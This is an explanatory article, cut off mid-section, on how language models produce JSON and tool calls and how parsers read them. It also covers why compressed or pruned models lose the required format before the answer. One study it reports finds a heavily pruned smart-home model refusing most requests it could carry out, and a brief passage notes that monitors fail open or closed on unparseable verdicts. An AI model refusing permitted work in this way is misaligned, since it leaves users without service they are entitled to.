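# How modified language models break JSON and tool calls, and what that does to agents and monitors

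## What is structured output, and how does software read it?

Structured output is text from a language model that follows a fixed format, so that a program can read it. A language model normally answers in prose, which software such as a calendar, a database or a payment system mostly can't use. Developers therefore ask the model for a stricter format, such as a record with named fields or a request to run a particular function, and ordinary software picks out the fields and acts on them. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such output, describes the basic difficulty, which is that the reading program needs an exact format but the model generates text by probability and doesn't guarantee one.

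Agents, programs in which a model works through a task by using software tools, depend on this arrangement at every step. So do many of the safety checks that monitor those agents. Developers also alter models after release, to make them cheaper to run or better at one job, and an altered model may still produce the right answer but misplace a bracket, so that the program reading the output discards it. Experiments can measure how often that happens and whether the format degrades more than the answers do, but understanding them requires some knowledge of the format and the programs that read it.

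The usual format is JSON. Its internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows four simple kinds of value: strings, numbers, true or false, and null. It also allows two containers, arrays and objects. An array is an ordered list in square brackets, and an object is a set of name and value pairs in curly brackets. Strings and names need double quotation marks, a colon separates a name from its value, and a comma separates one pair from the next.

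JSON sets the punctuation of an output but not which fields it must contain. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. Developers mostly write schemas in JSON Schema, a language that itself uses JSON syntax. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, treats a schema as a set of rules that determine whether any given JSON document is accepted or rejected. A validator is a program that checks documents against those rules.

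### One tool call, from prompt to result

Take an invented tool, `get_temperature`, and a user who asks how warm it is in Paris. The developer first describes the tool:

```
{
  "name": "get_temperature",
  "description": "Current temperature in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": {"type": "string"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
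    },
    "required": ["city", "unit"]
  }
}
```

Everything under `parameters` is a schema. It demands two fields, both strings, and `enum` limits the second to two values.

The model receives this description as part of one long sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long. A chat template converts the conversation and the tool descriptions into that sequence. Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives the template for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba with downloadable weights. Each turn starts with a control token, which marks structure and carries no ordinary text, followed by the name of the speaker's role. Another control token ends the turn. A system message at the top contains the tool descriptions between a pair of tags, followed by an instruction to write each call as a JSON object with a name and arguments, between `<tool_call>` and `</tool_call>`.

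The model then generates its reply one token at a time. With the tags spelled out in words, the raw text is:

```
OPENING TAG
{"name": "get_temperature", "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}}
CLOSING TAG
```

This is a tool call, which is structured output that names a function for other software to run and gives its arguments. The tags and the field names `name` and `arguments` form the envelope, the fixed wrapper that marks the text as a call. The JSON line has 86 characters. Qwen's rule of thumb is three to four characters per token, so the model produces the line in about 21 to 29 steps, one token per step.

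Next comes the parser, the program that turns the model's text into data. It usually lives in the serving engine, the software that runs the model and passes its replies on. The source code of vLLM, a popular serving engine, includes a parser for exactly this envelope. It searches the reply for the opening tag, takes the text up to the closing tag, decodes that text as JSON, and looks up `name` and `arguments`. The application receives:

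```
function:   get_temperature
arguments:  {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius"}
```

Nothing has run yet. A model "cannot actually call the tool itself", in the words of Hugging Face's *Tool use*; it only requests a call. The running is the job of the scaffold, the program around the model that parses its calls (or has the engine do so), executes them and returns the results. The sample scaffold in Qwen's *Function Calling* needs only a few lines for this: find the function with that name, decode the arguments, run the function, add the result to the conversation. For the Paris call the result might be:

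```
{"temperature": 11.5, "unit": "celsius"}
```

Qwen3's template wraps the result in a third pair of tags and presents it to the model as a special kind of user message. The application then sends back the whole history, which includes the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and its output, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. The model runs a second time and generates an ordinary sentence telling the user that it is 11.5 degrees in Paris.

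Other model families use other envelopes. Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* shows a call that contains no JSON. It consists of the word `call`, a colon, the function's name, and then field names without quotation marks, with a special token on either side of each string. Some models write their calls as lines of Python. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists a separate parser for each of these families, and the developer has to select the one that matches the model. The parser for Qwen3 treats even a flawless Gemma call as plain text, because the opening tag differs by one character.

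### Three levels of correctness

A reply can be right or wrong at three levels, and most confusion about broken output comes from mixing them up.

The lowest level is valid syntax. The fragment `{"city": "Paris, France, "unit": "celsius"}` fails at this level because the city name has no closing quotation mark, so the decoder cannot find the end of the name.

Valid JSON must also match the schema. `{"city": 75001, "unit": "celsius"}` is valid JSON, but it has a Paris postcode where the city's name should be. The `type` keyword in JSON Schema (2020) admits a value only if it belongs to a listed type. Without quotation marks, 75001 is a number, so a validator rejects it if the schema requires a string. vLLM warns of a similar mistake in Llama models, which sometimes write an array as a string.

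The highest level is correct content. This reply passes the first two levels and fails the third:

```
{"city": "Paris, Texas", "unit": "celsius"}
```

A tool call can be valid JSON, with values the schema allows, and still be wrong, for example if it names a Paris outside France when the user meant the French city. In Hugging Face's Paris example, the user names no country, and the model infers France and Celsius. A validator can't check such inferences because the schema doesn't record what the user wanted.

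The first two levels make up the format. A format failure breaks the required form, and a content failure keeps the form but gives a wrong answer, tool or value. A parse failure is a format failure in which the parser could not recover the required data at all. The postcode call is a format failure, but it still parses.

### How replies break, and what parsers do with them

Structured output commonly breaks in only a few ways, but the same parser handles them very differently. The right-hand column is based on how the Qwen3 parser's code handles a complete reply.

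| Break | Example | What vLLM's parser returns |
|---|---|---|
| Closing tag missing | the reply ends after the last bracket | a normal call |
| Opening tag missing | the reply starts at the first bracket | no call |
| Missing quote | `"name": "get_temperature,` | no call |
| Renamed envelope field | `parameters` for `arguments` | no call |
| Renamed argument | `town` for `city` | a call with the wrong field |
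| Number for a string | `"city": 75001` | a call containing the number |
| Prose before the opening tag | "Let me check that." | a call, plus the prose as text |
| Prose between the tags | "Here is the call:" | no call |
| Truncation | `"city": "Par` | no call |

The parser never compares the arguments with the schema, so a renamed argument, or a number where the schema doesn't allow one, passes through to the function, which may crash or behave unexpectedly. When the parser finds no call, it returns the entire reply to the application as ordinary text, with a flag indicating that the model called no tool. If the JSON was at fault, the error goes into the server's log, so to the application a failed call looks much like a model that chose to answer in words.

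When the engine streams a reply, it forwards the text while the model is still generating it. The same parser then sends the function's name as soon as it appears, followed by the arguments piece by piece, without first decoding the JSON. A truncated call can therefore arrive as plain text when streaming is off and as a real call with incomplete arguments when it is on. Qwen's advice for production code is to expect calls that do not parse and to have countermeasures ready.

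Parsing can also fail when the model makes no mistake. In some models, the tool-call tags are special tokens, and engines often strip special tokens before passing text along. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the parser turns this stripping off because it would remove the tags before the parser could read them.

A strict parser rejects any deviation, and a tolerant one accepts or repairs some. Vary the Paris call slightly:

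```
{"name": "get_temperature", "arguments": {"city": "Paris, France", "unit": "celsius",}
```

The text has a stray comma after "celsius" and lacks its final bracket. Python's standard JSON decoder, which the parser in the table relies on, stops with an error, so the parser finds no usable call. PyPI's *json_repair*, a Python package that repairs JSON produced by language models, tries the standard decoder first and applies its own repair rules only if that fails. Here it removes the comma, adds the bracket and returns the call that the model evidently meant.

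The standards differ on whether a parser may accept invalid JSON. Bray requires a parser to accept all valid JSON and permits it to accept other forms too. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from the committee that standardises JavaScript, says a conforming program should not accept invalid text. In practice, parsers have been lenient for years. In a comparison of JSON parsers, seriot.ch (2016) found that accepting a trailing comma was a common extension. Parsers also differ on text whose punctuation is valid. Bray warns that when an object repeats a name, such as `city`, many parsers keep only the last value, while others report an error or return both.

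Tolerant parsing can also turn a visible format failure into a content failure that goes unnoticed. The documentation for PyPI's package describes models' mistakes as "simple enough to be fixed without destroying the content", which is true of a stray comma but much less safe to assume for truncation. If a call to delete the folder `/home/anna/old_backups` breaks off after `/home/anna`, closing the quotation mark and the brackets produces a valid call to delete the wrong folder. The package can also fill gaps from a schema, and in its "salvage" mode it may complete a missing required field with the first value on the `enum` list. For the weather tool, that value is Celsius, whatever the user asked for.

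Some parsers instead tolerate variations in the envelope. A parser for Llama models in EasyDeL, a library for training and running models, ignores the text around the JSON and accepts `parameters` as well as `arguments`. It would parse three of the failed calls in the table: the ones with the missing opening tag, the renamed envelope field and the prose between the tags. But a parser that searches a whole reply for anything shaped like a call may also find one that the model was only quoting.

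An engine can prevent many of these breaks during generation by using constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema. With automatic tool choice, vLLM uses constrained decoding only if the developer marks a tool as strict.

### Who reads structured output

Scaffolds are the most obvious readers, because an agent cannot act without a parsed call. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) uses the term "structured tool calling" for the standard practice of making models fit their requests to rigid JSON or XML schemas (XML is an older format built from tags).

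A monitor is a model or program that judges another model's inputs, outputs or actions and reports a verdict, for instance as a JSON object with a suspicion score and a reason. A guard model is a model trained as a safety classifier. Its output is often just a label, such as safe or unsafe, perhaps with a code for the type of harm. Even this short output needs a format, because a program has to find the label to decide whether to block something. If it finds none, the system either permits the action (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed).

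Evaluation scripts, the programs that score models on tests, also read structured output. Geng and colleagues run a validator over each output to check whether it fits its schema. A script that looks for a final answer in a set place does a similar but simpler check. If it marks an unreadable reply as wrong, a format failure is recorded as a lack of knowledge. Johnson and colleagues log the raw output and the parser's result for every trial, so a researcher can later distinguish format failures from lack of knowledge.

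### Four ways of modifying a model

A modified model is one that somebody has changed after its release training, usually in one of four ways.

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, in fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to eight halves the memory the weights need but introduces a small rounding error in most of them. Developers quantise models to run them on cheaper hardware, and the practice is routine enough that Qwen offers quantised versions of Qwen3, including one in an eight-bit format called FP8.

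Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole neurons or layers, again to make the model smaller and faster. Developers try to remove the parts that contribute least, which they have to estimate from a sample of text.

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer, as it runs. For example, it can make the model refuse more requests or fewer, without changing the weights. Researchers like it because it needs no retraining and they can switch it off.

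Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights or adds a few new ones. Developers use it to teach a model a task, a style or a policy. It is also one way models learn to call tools. In *ACLArena*, a study of training agents in stages, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a base model that did not make structured tool calls. They fine-tuned it on filtered examples to teach the format, then trained it further by trial and error. That model learned its tool-call format through changes to the same weights that hold everything else it learned, so later changes to those weights can affect the format.

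## Does the format break before the content does?

Most published comparisons can't show whether the format breaks before the content, because they change several things at once. They compare a task in which the model writes an answer and a program checks it for an exact match with a multiple-choice task on another subject, where a guess is often right. If the score on the first task falls further, the cause could be the format, the subject or the scoring.

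Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, kept the questions the same and varied the form of the reply. They damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, in seven ways at rising strength. Four kinds of damage were random: adding noise to weights, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The other three were compression methods that developers use: Wanda and SparseGPT, which prune, and GPTQ, which quantises. For most analyses, they wrote down their predictions and pass marks in advance, so the failed predictions are on record too.

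### One question in four formats

The models faced 16 short-answer tasks of 300 questions each, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, finding a code in the prompt and answering science questions. Every question came in four formats. If it asked for the capital of France, the correct replies would be:

```
choosing:       (no text; "Paris" must be the likeliest candidate)
bare answer:    Paris
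JSON:           {"answer": "Paris"}
written twice:  Paris, Paris
```

A JSON reply or a doubled answer counted as correct only if it had the right content and matched its template exactly, apart from spaces. Many parsers accept looser formatting.

Wang and Bagci describe how each task fares in each format with one number, the fragility exponent. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero:

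```
c(d) = (a(d) − κ) / (a(0) − κ)
```

Here a(d) is the accuracy at damage strength d, a(0) is the accuracy of the intact model, and κ is what a guesser would score, for example 0.25 with four options. The result, c, is 1 for the intact model and 0 for one that has sunk to guessing. They then fit a curve:

```
c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d))
```

h(d) measures how much the damage has hurt the model overall and is the same for every task. The exponent n is specific to each task and format, and a higher n means the score falls faster. If a task with n = 1 keeps 90% of its score, a task with n = 2 keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Within each combination of model and damage, the curve explained 70–95% of the variation.

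The table gives the median exponents relative to choosing. The last column applies the formula to the figures for random damage.

| Format | Exponent, random damage | Exponent, compression | Score kept when choosing keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 85% |
| JSON | 2.5 | 2.1 | 77% |
| Written twice | 8 | 6.5 | 43% |

The four formats kept this order in 25 of 26 combinations of model and random damage, and in 19 of 21 with compression. Part of the gap arises because writing even a bare answer, with no brackets, is more fragile than picking it from a list. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same pattern in pruned models. For many questions that the original model could answer both ways, the pruned model could only pick the answer from a list. Smaller Qwen models were an exception, because they more often lost the ability to pick the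 answer too.

The JSON row is a better guide to real software than the row below it, where the model had to write its answer twice. That is an unusual request, and in an early trial the undamaged Mistral model got only 25% of simple additions right in that format. At medium damage, more than half of the failures kept the two-part pattern but filled it in wrongly, which is not much like leaving out a bracket in JSON. Wang and Bagci expected JSON to be the more fragile format because its template has more characters to get right. They tried four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence, and none accounted for the actual order.

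A more realistic test used 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool calls, on four models damaged by noise or by Wanda pruning. Of the errors the damage caused, 68.4% were format failures, and 77.4% of those had the right function and arguments. So roughly half of all the new errors were correct calls in an unacceptable format. Under strict scoring, the task's exponent was 2.3 times what it was when only the function and arguments counted.

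### How securely the model holds an answer

Besides format, the answer margin also influences which tasks fail early. This margin is the gap in log-probability between the correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one, and Wang and Bagci measured it before damaging the models. In every model, tasks with smaller margins failed earlier, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. The intact model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so difficulty alone doesn't account for this pattern.

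They also derive the form that the link should take. Suppose an answer has margin m, and damage adds a random disturbance of typical size σ. The answer survives as long as the disturbance doesn't cancel the margin, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ. But in the fitted curve, a task's fragility multiplies the strength of the damage. The only function of a ratio that splits into such a product is a power law:

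```
n ∝ m^(−β)
```

Across the eight models, the median estimate of β was 1.95. When β is 2, halving the margin makes a task four times as fragile. Wang and Bagci ran this analysis on data they had already seen, so the result still needs to be tested on new models.

The margin is a much better predictor for tasks than for formats. A margin measured at each decisive token of the full output predicted almost nothing within a format, and it wrongly ranked JSON as the most fragile of the three written formats. Adding one effect for the task to one for the format explained a median of 89% of the variation in the log exponents, so asking for JSON makes almost every task more fragile without much changing which tasks fail first.

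### Cutting out whole layers

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested four small models, of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, on full schemas and tool calls, which are harder than producing a JSON object with one field. The schemas came from JSONSchemaBench and the tool calls from the Berkeley benchmark. The researchers removed the layers that changed their input least, then measured six abilities: structured output, function calling, instruction following, mathematics, safety refusal and knowledge. Afterwards they briefly retrained each model to see which abilities would return.

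Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of the original model's score that remained, first after the cut and then after retraining on one million tokens.

| Model | Layers removed | Function calling | Structured output | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.00 → 0.88 | 0.06 → 1.49 | 0.07 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.21 |
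| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.90 | 0.06 → 0.15 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.21 |

Function calling collapsed in all four models. Two of them also lost nearly all of their structured-output ability, while OLMo kept about half. Most of Llama's and Qwen's failures were outputs that didn't parse. After the cut, Llama produced parseable JSON for 10% of the structured-output prompts and a parseable call for 6% of the function-calling prompts. For Qwen, the figures were 16% and 0%. So few calls parsed that the scores can't show whether the models could still choose the right function.

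The lightest of the four cuts removed an eighth of the model's layers, and Qwen lost a quarter. Dhoka and colleagues chose the depth for each model so that its abilities would be damaged but still measurable, so the table can't be used to rank the models by toughness. They also tried lighter cuts. Removing four of Qwen's 28 layers still left function calling at 0.00 and mathematics at 0.01. But when Llama lost a single layer, a kind of content failed first, with mathematics falling to 0.35 while the model kept at least 0.75 of every other ability.

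The retraining took only a few hundred updates, mostly to small add-on matrices rather than the original weights. The training examples were outputs from the unpruned model, filtered to keep those that showed the skill, such as JSON that matched its schema. Function calling recovered to between 0.54 and 0.97 of its original level, while mathematics reached 0.38 at best. Llama's structured output reached 1.49 times its original score, which was only 0.32. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics recovered further, to between 0.29 and 0.58, but SmolLM2's function calling fell from 0.93 to 0.77.

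The experiment fits the explanation that the models never lost the ability to choose a function and retraining only repaired the format, but it can't establish this. The retraining examples closely resembled the tests, so the models may have relearned the task, and Dhoka and colleagues warn that recovery could be weaker elsewhere.

### Guessing and strict scoring

The pruned models kept 0.57 to 0.87 of their original knowledge scores, a far larger share than they kept of their function-calling scores, but much of what remained could be achieved by guessing. The knowledge test had four options per question, so random guessing would score 0.25. Llama's score fell from 0.32 to about 0.24. That is a loss of about a quarter of its raw score but all of its margin above chance, which was only 0.07 before pruning.

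Correction for chance fixes this by subtracting the score expected from guessing before comparing results, as in Wang and Bagci's first formula. This matters a great deal for claims about format, because content tests are often multiple choice, while a model is very unlikely to guess a valid tool call. Without the correction, performance on almost any test of structured output will look more fragile than performance on a multiple-choice test.

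After the correction, the order in which abilities broke varied much more across the four families in the layer study. Dhoka and colleagues found that agreement between the rankings fell from 0.92 to 0.62 on Kendall's W, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Function calling and mathematics stayed near the bottom in every family, but the order of the rest differed. On average, structured output ranked third, with knowledge close behind.

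Wang and Bagci found the same weakness in older work. They audited 20 studies of damaged models and could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the gap between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format. One of the nine came from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where the models kept a much larger share of their scores on classification than on written answers. Correction reduced that gap from 0.27–0.40 to 0.06–0.25.

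The correction also depends on a judgement about chance. A damaged model that writes a stray sentence isn't really guessing among four options, so chance should arguably be zero for every written answer. When Wang and Bagci set it to zero, choosing an option was more robust than writing a bare answer in only five of the eight models, short of the seven they required. This judgement matters less when comparing bare answers with JSON, because both are written and have the same chance level.

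Strict scoring can also exaggerate the damage. When scores were near half their original level, the measured loss for JSON was 1.0 to 1.8 times as large under strict scoring as under a content-only check. For bare answers, the two methods agreed.

Looser scoring can also mismeasure content. Wang and Bagci's content check accepts the right answer almost anywhere in a reply, so it overrates models that ramble. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, compared strict and flexible scoring on school mathematics and found that flexible scoring can err in the other direction, because it may pick up a later, irrelevant number in a pruned model's output. In their test of emotional understanding, compressed models often scored close to the original while fewer of their replies could be parsed. For one pruned DeepSeek model, the number of parseable replies fell from 169.7 to 108.2, and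 the test could no longer produce a score.

### Where the simple ranking fails

Wang and Bagci limit their claims to short answers, and their results on longer tasks support that limit. They ran four longer tasks on four models: mathematics with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling. If the order of failure were general, each task would have kept roughly the same rank among all the measures whether the damage was noise or Wanda pruning. Only 10 of the 16 task-model pairs (62.5%) did, below the pass mark of 75%. Mathematics became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. Instruction following stayed among the most robust quarter of measures throughout, although one might expect it to break along with format.

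However, that robustness depends on the method. Ning and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model satisfied every instruction in 72% of prompts, both before and after one form of four-bit quantisation. After pruning that removed two of every four weights, it did so in 45%.

GPTQ quantisation was the other failure. Within a single model, tasks failed in much the same order under GPTQ as under random damage. But the order in one model barely predicted the order in another, with a median correlation of 0.095, against more than 0.92 for each pruning method. That comparison had only six pairs of models. The failure also concerns which tasks break first, not whether JSON breaks before a bare answer. The format order mostly held across the 21 compression cases, which include GPTQ.

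Output length also matters. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) compressed two mixture-of-experts models of about 30 billion parameters and tested them on real tasks from a web-hosting company. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so developers can save memory by deleting or merging some experts. On the short tasks, with typical answers of 11 to 24 tokens, at least 99.7% of the JSON stayed valid and the failures were wrong answers. Constrained decoding guaranteed some of that validity, but one of the three short tasks ran without it.

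The results were very different for marketing emails, which were HTML inside JSON and typically ran to 2,724 tokens. Broken output rules accounted for 89.8–95.2% of each significant loss, and the emails that passed the rules were nearly as good as before. Those rules cover more than syntax and schema. In the most damaged Qwen model, invalid JSON rose from 1.1% to 12.2% of replies, while emails too wide for a phone screen, which a JSON parser can't detect, rose from 10.0% to 51.7%.

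After retraining, content can break before format. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, then retrained them on about 50,000 examples. In the models without mixture-of-experts layers, 50% pruning reduced accuracy by 21.1 points for the operation, 24.2 for the device, 14.5 for argument names and 20.7 for argument values. The parts that a schema supplies held up better than the details of the particular home. Heavy pruning also made some models refuse most requests. One rejected 80.8% of the requests it could have carried out, up from 7.7%. The prompt had given it a fixed phrase for refusals, which a program can easily read.

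Single-letter answers have almost no format to break. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models to answer questions about social groups with a single letter, where the correct choice was that the text didn't give the answer. They then used Wanda to remove 70% of the weights. After pruning, the models picked the stereotyped option at least once in five runs on 47–59% of the questions where they had never picked it before. Those replies were all valid letters, so a format check would have passed them.

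### What "disproportionate" can mean

A damaged model often still has the answer to a question but can no longer put it in the required form. The damage to structured output is "disproportionate" in this sense, but structured output isn't always the first ability to fail. Mathematics sometimes fails first, and short JSON may hardly suffer.

When Wang and Bagci ignored the template and checked only for the right answer, the exponent for JSON dropped from 2.5 to 1.64, compared with 1.45 for the bare answer. Most of JSON's extra fragility therefore comes from the template. Their paired results also support this. When a damaged model failed a question in the written-twice format, it answered the same question correctly in bare form 69% of the time, while the reverse happened in 1–4% of cases.

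With these exponents, the formula gives rough estimates of the effect. Under light damage, which leaves the score for choosing at 90% of its original level, the right answer should appear in JSON replies 84% as often as before, but in usable form only 77% as often. Under damage heavy enough to halve the score for choosing, the figures are 32% and 18%, so the program would be unable to use almost half of the surviving answers. These estimates are for a tiny JSON object and an exact template, without retraining, so a longer tool call or a tolerant parser would change them.

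The rise in template failures is also a poor predictor of how much content a model has lost. Wang and Bagci tested this prediction on a model left out of the fitting. The rise in failures explained 38% of the variation in content loss, short of the 50% they had required, though perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, did far worse. A team that counts parse failures learns how often its software will reject a reply, but still has to check the accepted replies for wrong answers.

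## Why can a small change ruin a whole output?

Intact models usually get the format right more reliably than the answer, so it is odd that a damaged model can keep the answer and lose the format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that 19 of 21 unmodified models produced invalid JSON in under 2% of replies. Yet even models whose output fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17–31% of the values wrong. An explanation of why the format breaks therefore has to show how slight damage to many tokens the model normally gets right can ruin the whole output.

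### How errors multiply

Suppose a tool call has 40 structural tokens, such as brackets, quotation marks and field names, and all of them must be right. If each one is right with probability 0.999, or with probability 0.99, the chance that the whole structure is right is:

```
0.999^40 ≈ 0.96
0.99^40  ≈ 0.67
```

An error rate that rises from one token in a thousand to one in a hundred would be hard to notice in prose, but here it increases the share of broken tool calls from 4% to 33%.

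This calculation assumes that every token has the same chance of error and that errors are independent of one another. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that both assumptions are wrong. They cite studies in which only 5–10% of tokens depended on distant parts of the text, while nearby words largely settled the rest, and they propose separate error rates for the two groups:

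```
P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)
```

Here k of the n tokens are hard. In JSON, the colon after a field name is easy, but a closing bracket may depend on an opening bracket hundreds of tokens earlier. If only 4 of the 40 tokens have a 1% error rate and the other 36 have a 0.01% error rate, the whole structure is right 96% of the time, compared with 67% if all 40 have a 1% error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their formula from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data, so it is more useful as a criticism of the simple calculation than as a replacement for it.

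Errors are also likely to cluster to some extent, because the same changed weights produce every bracket after quantisation or pruning. The share of correct outputs depends on how much they cluster. With an average error rate of 1% at each of 40 positions, that share could be anywhere from 60%, if no output contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of outputs.

Errors may also build up inside the model before any wrong token appears. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes that in repetitive tasks such as arithmetic, small errors in attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. The paper's formula needs only a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, and it fitted results from Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on most tasks.

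### How a token changes

At each step, the model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A token's margin is the gap in score between the right token and its best rival. If only those two tokens are in play, the probability of the right one is:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))
```

| Margin | Chance that one token is right | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|---|
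| 7 | 0.9991 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 48% |

With a margin of 4, the right token is still about 55 times as likely as its rival, but more than half of the outputs contain an error.

These figures apply when the software samples, picking each token at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the token with the highest score, so all 40 tokens come out right whether the margin is 4 or 7. A greedy choice changes only if damage raises a rival's score, relative to the right token's, by more than the original margin. Wang and Bagci used greedy decoding throughout, so the failures they found must have come from damage that gave a wrong token the highest score, not from bad luck in sampling.

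The failure rate can rise much faster than the damage. Suppose that all 40 margins are 7 and that damage shifts each one at random, following a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2. About 99% of outputs survive. If the standard deviation grows to 3, only 67% do. A few tokens with small margins can also cause most of the failures. If the standard deviation is 2 and one token has a margin of 2, that token fails 16% of the time, while the other 39 together cause a failure less than 1% of the time.

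Experiments confirm that outputs diverge where margins are small. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, a change few developers would call a modification. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems diverged between the two formats. The median margin at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in matched answers that stayed the same. After one token changed, the model continued from different text, and 24 of the 59 pairs differed in length.

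Du and colleagues also recomputed the model's final layer at higher precision, but only at the roughly 1% of steps where the margin was tiny. On one type of graphics card, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22–36 percentage points in the models where it worked. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once, because errors from earlier layers then dominated.

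Quantisation produces larger shifts but a similar pattern. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared four-bit and eight-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems. The two versions preferred different tokens at 3.79% of 36,724 steps. A small margin identified those steps with a score of 0.959, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the four-bit model wrote freely, its text typically diverged from the eight-bit version's after about two tokens.

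In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise damaged copies of 19 models. Under light damage, the number of changed tokens depended on how many margins were near zero, and the damage lowered margins about as often as it raised them. But with two-bit weights, 94–100% of the preferred tokens changed, so a wide margin does not protect against damage that severe.

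Random noise also describes the damage imperfectly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines quantised reward models, which score replies instead of writing them. In these models, 88.9–100% of changed decisions had margins of less than two noise units. The pattern held less well for language models used as judges. Quantisation changed 37.6% of one Qwen model's decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because it also changed decisions with margins of three to five noise units.

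Most structural tokens probably have wide margins. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that converting Qwen3-32B to a four-bit format called NVFP4 changed 8.3–12.7% of its preferred tokens on ordinary text. If structural tokens changed even 8.3% of the time, only about 3% of 40-token structures would be left intact. Yet the compressed models that Rasymas and Kvedaras tested produced valid short JSON at least 99.7% of the time, although those models were compressed with a different method.

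The weak tokens may be the ones where JSON competes with prose. After reading a question, a model could begin its reply with a curly bracket, "Sure" or a code fence. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found evidence of this competition across 11 models. When constrained decoding forced the models to write structured output, it pushed them away from natural language and into lower-probability alternatives. This is consistent with thin margins at the start of a reply, but doesn't show that they occur there.

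### Why prose survives and JSON doesn't

A changed token does little harm in prose. People understand "It's 11.5 degrees in Paris" and "It is 11.5 degrees in Paris" the same way. But if a model writes a comma instead of the colon in `{"city": "Paris"}`, a strict parser rejects the whole object, including the correct city, because it accepts only fully valid JSON.

Strictness is only part of the reason. Python is about as strict as a JSON parser, but Du and colleagues found that programs often give the same result despite changes to their text. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in the two number formats only 26.2% of the time, but the results of running the programs agreed 97.6% of the time. Many different programs solve the same problem, so a changed token often leads to another solution. JSON also allows some variation,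 such as in spacing and field order, but at most structural positions only one or two tokens are legal.

Some of the fragility therefore comes from the parser. Like Wang and Bagci's content-only check, a tolerant parser accepts some outputs that contain errors, but doesn't make the model less likely to produce those errors.

### How models keep track of brackets and quotes

A closing bracket is correct only if it matches the most recent bracket that is still open. Ordinary programs track open brackets in a list called a stack, adding each bracket when it opens and removing it when it closes. A language model has no built-in stack, so it has to work out which brackets are open from the earlier text. Researchers have traced how some models do this.

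In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which left few enough connections to follow by hand. One model's circuit for closing a string needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. In a much later layer, an attention head finds that quotation mark and copies its type to the current position, and the model writes the matching closing mark.

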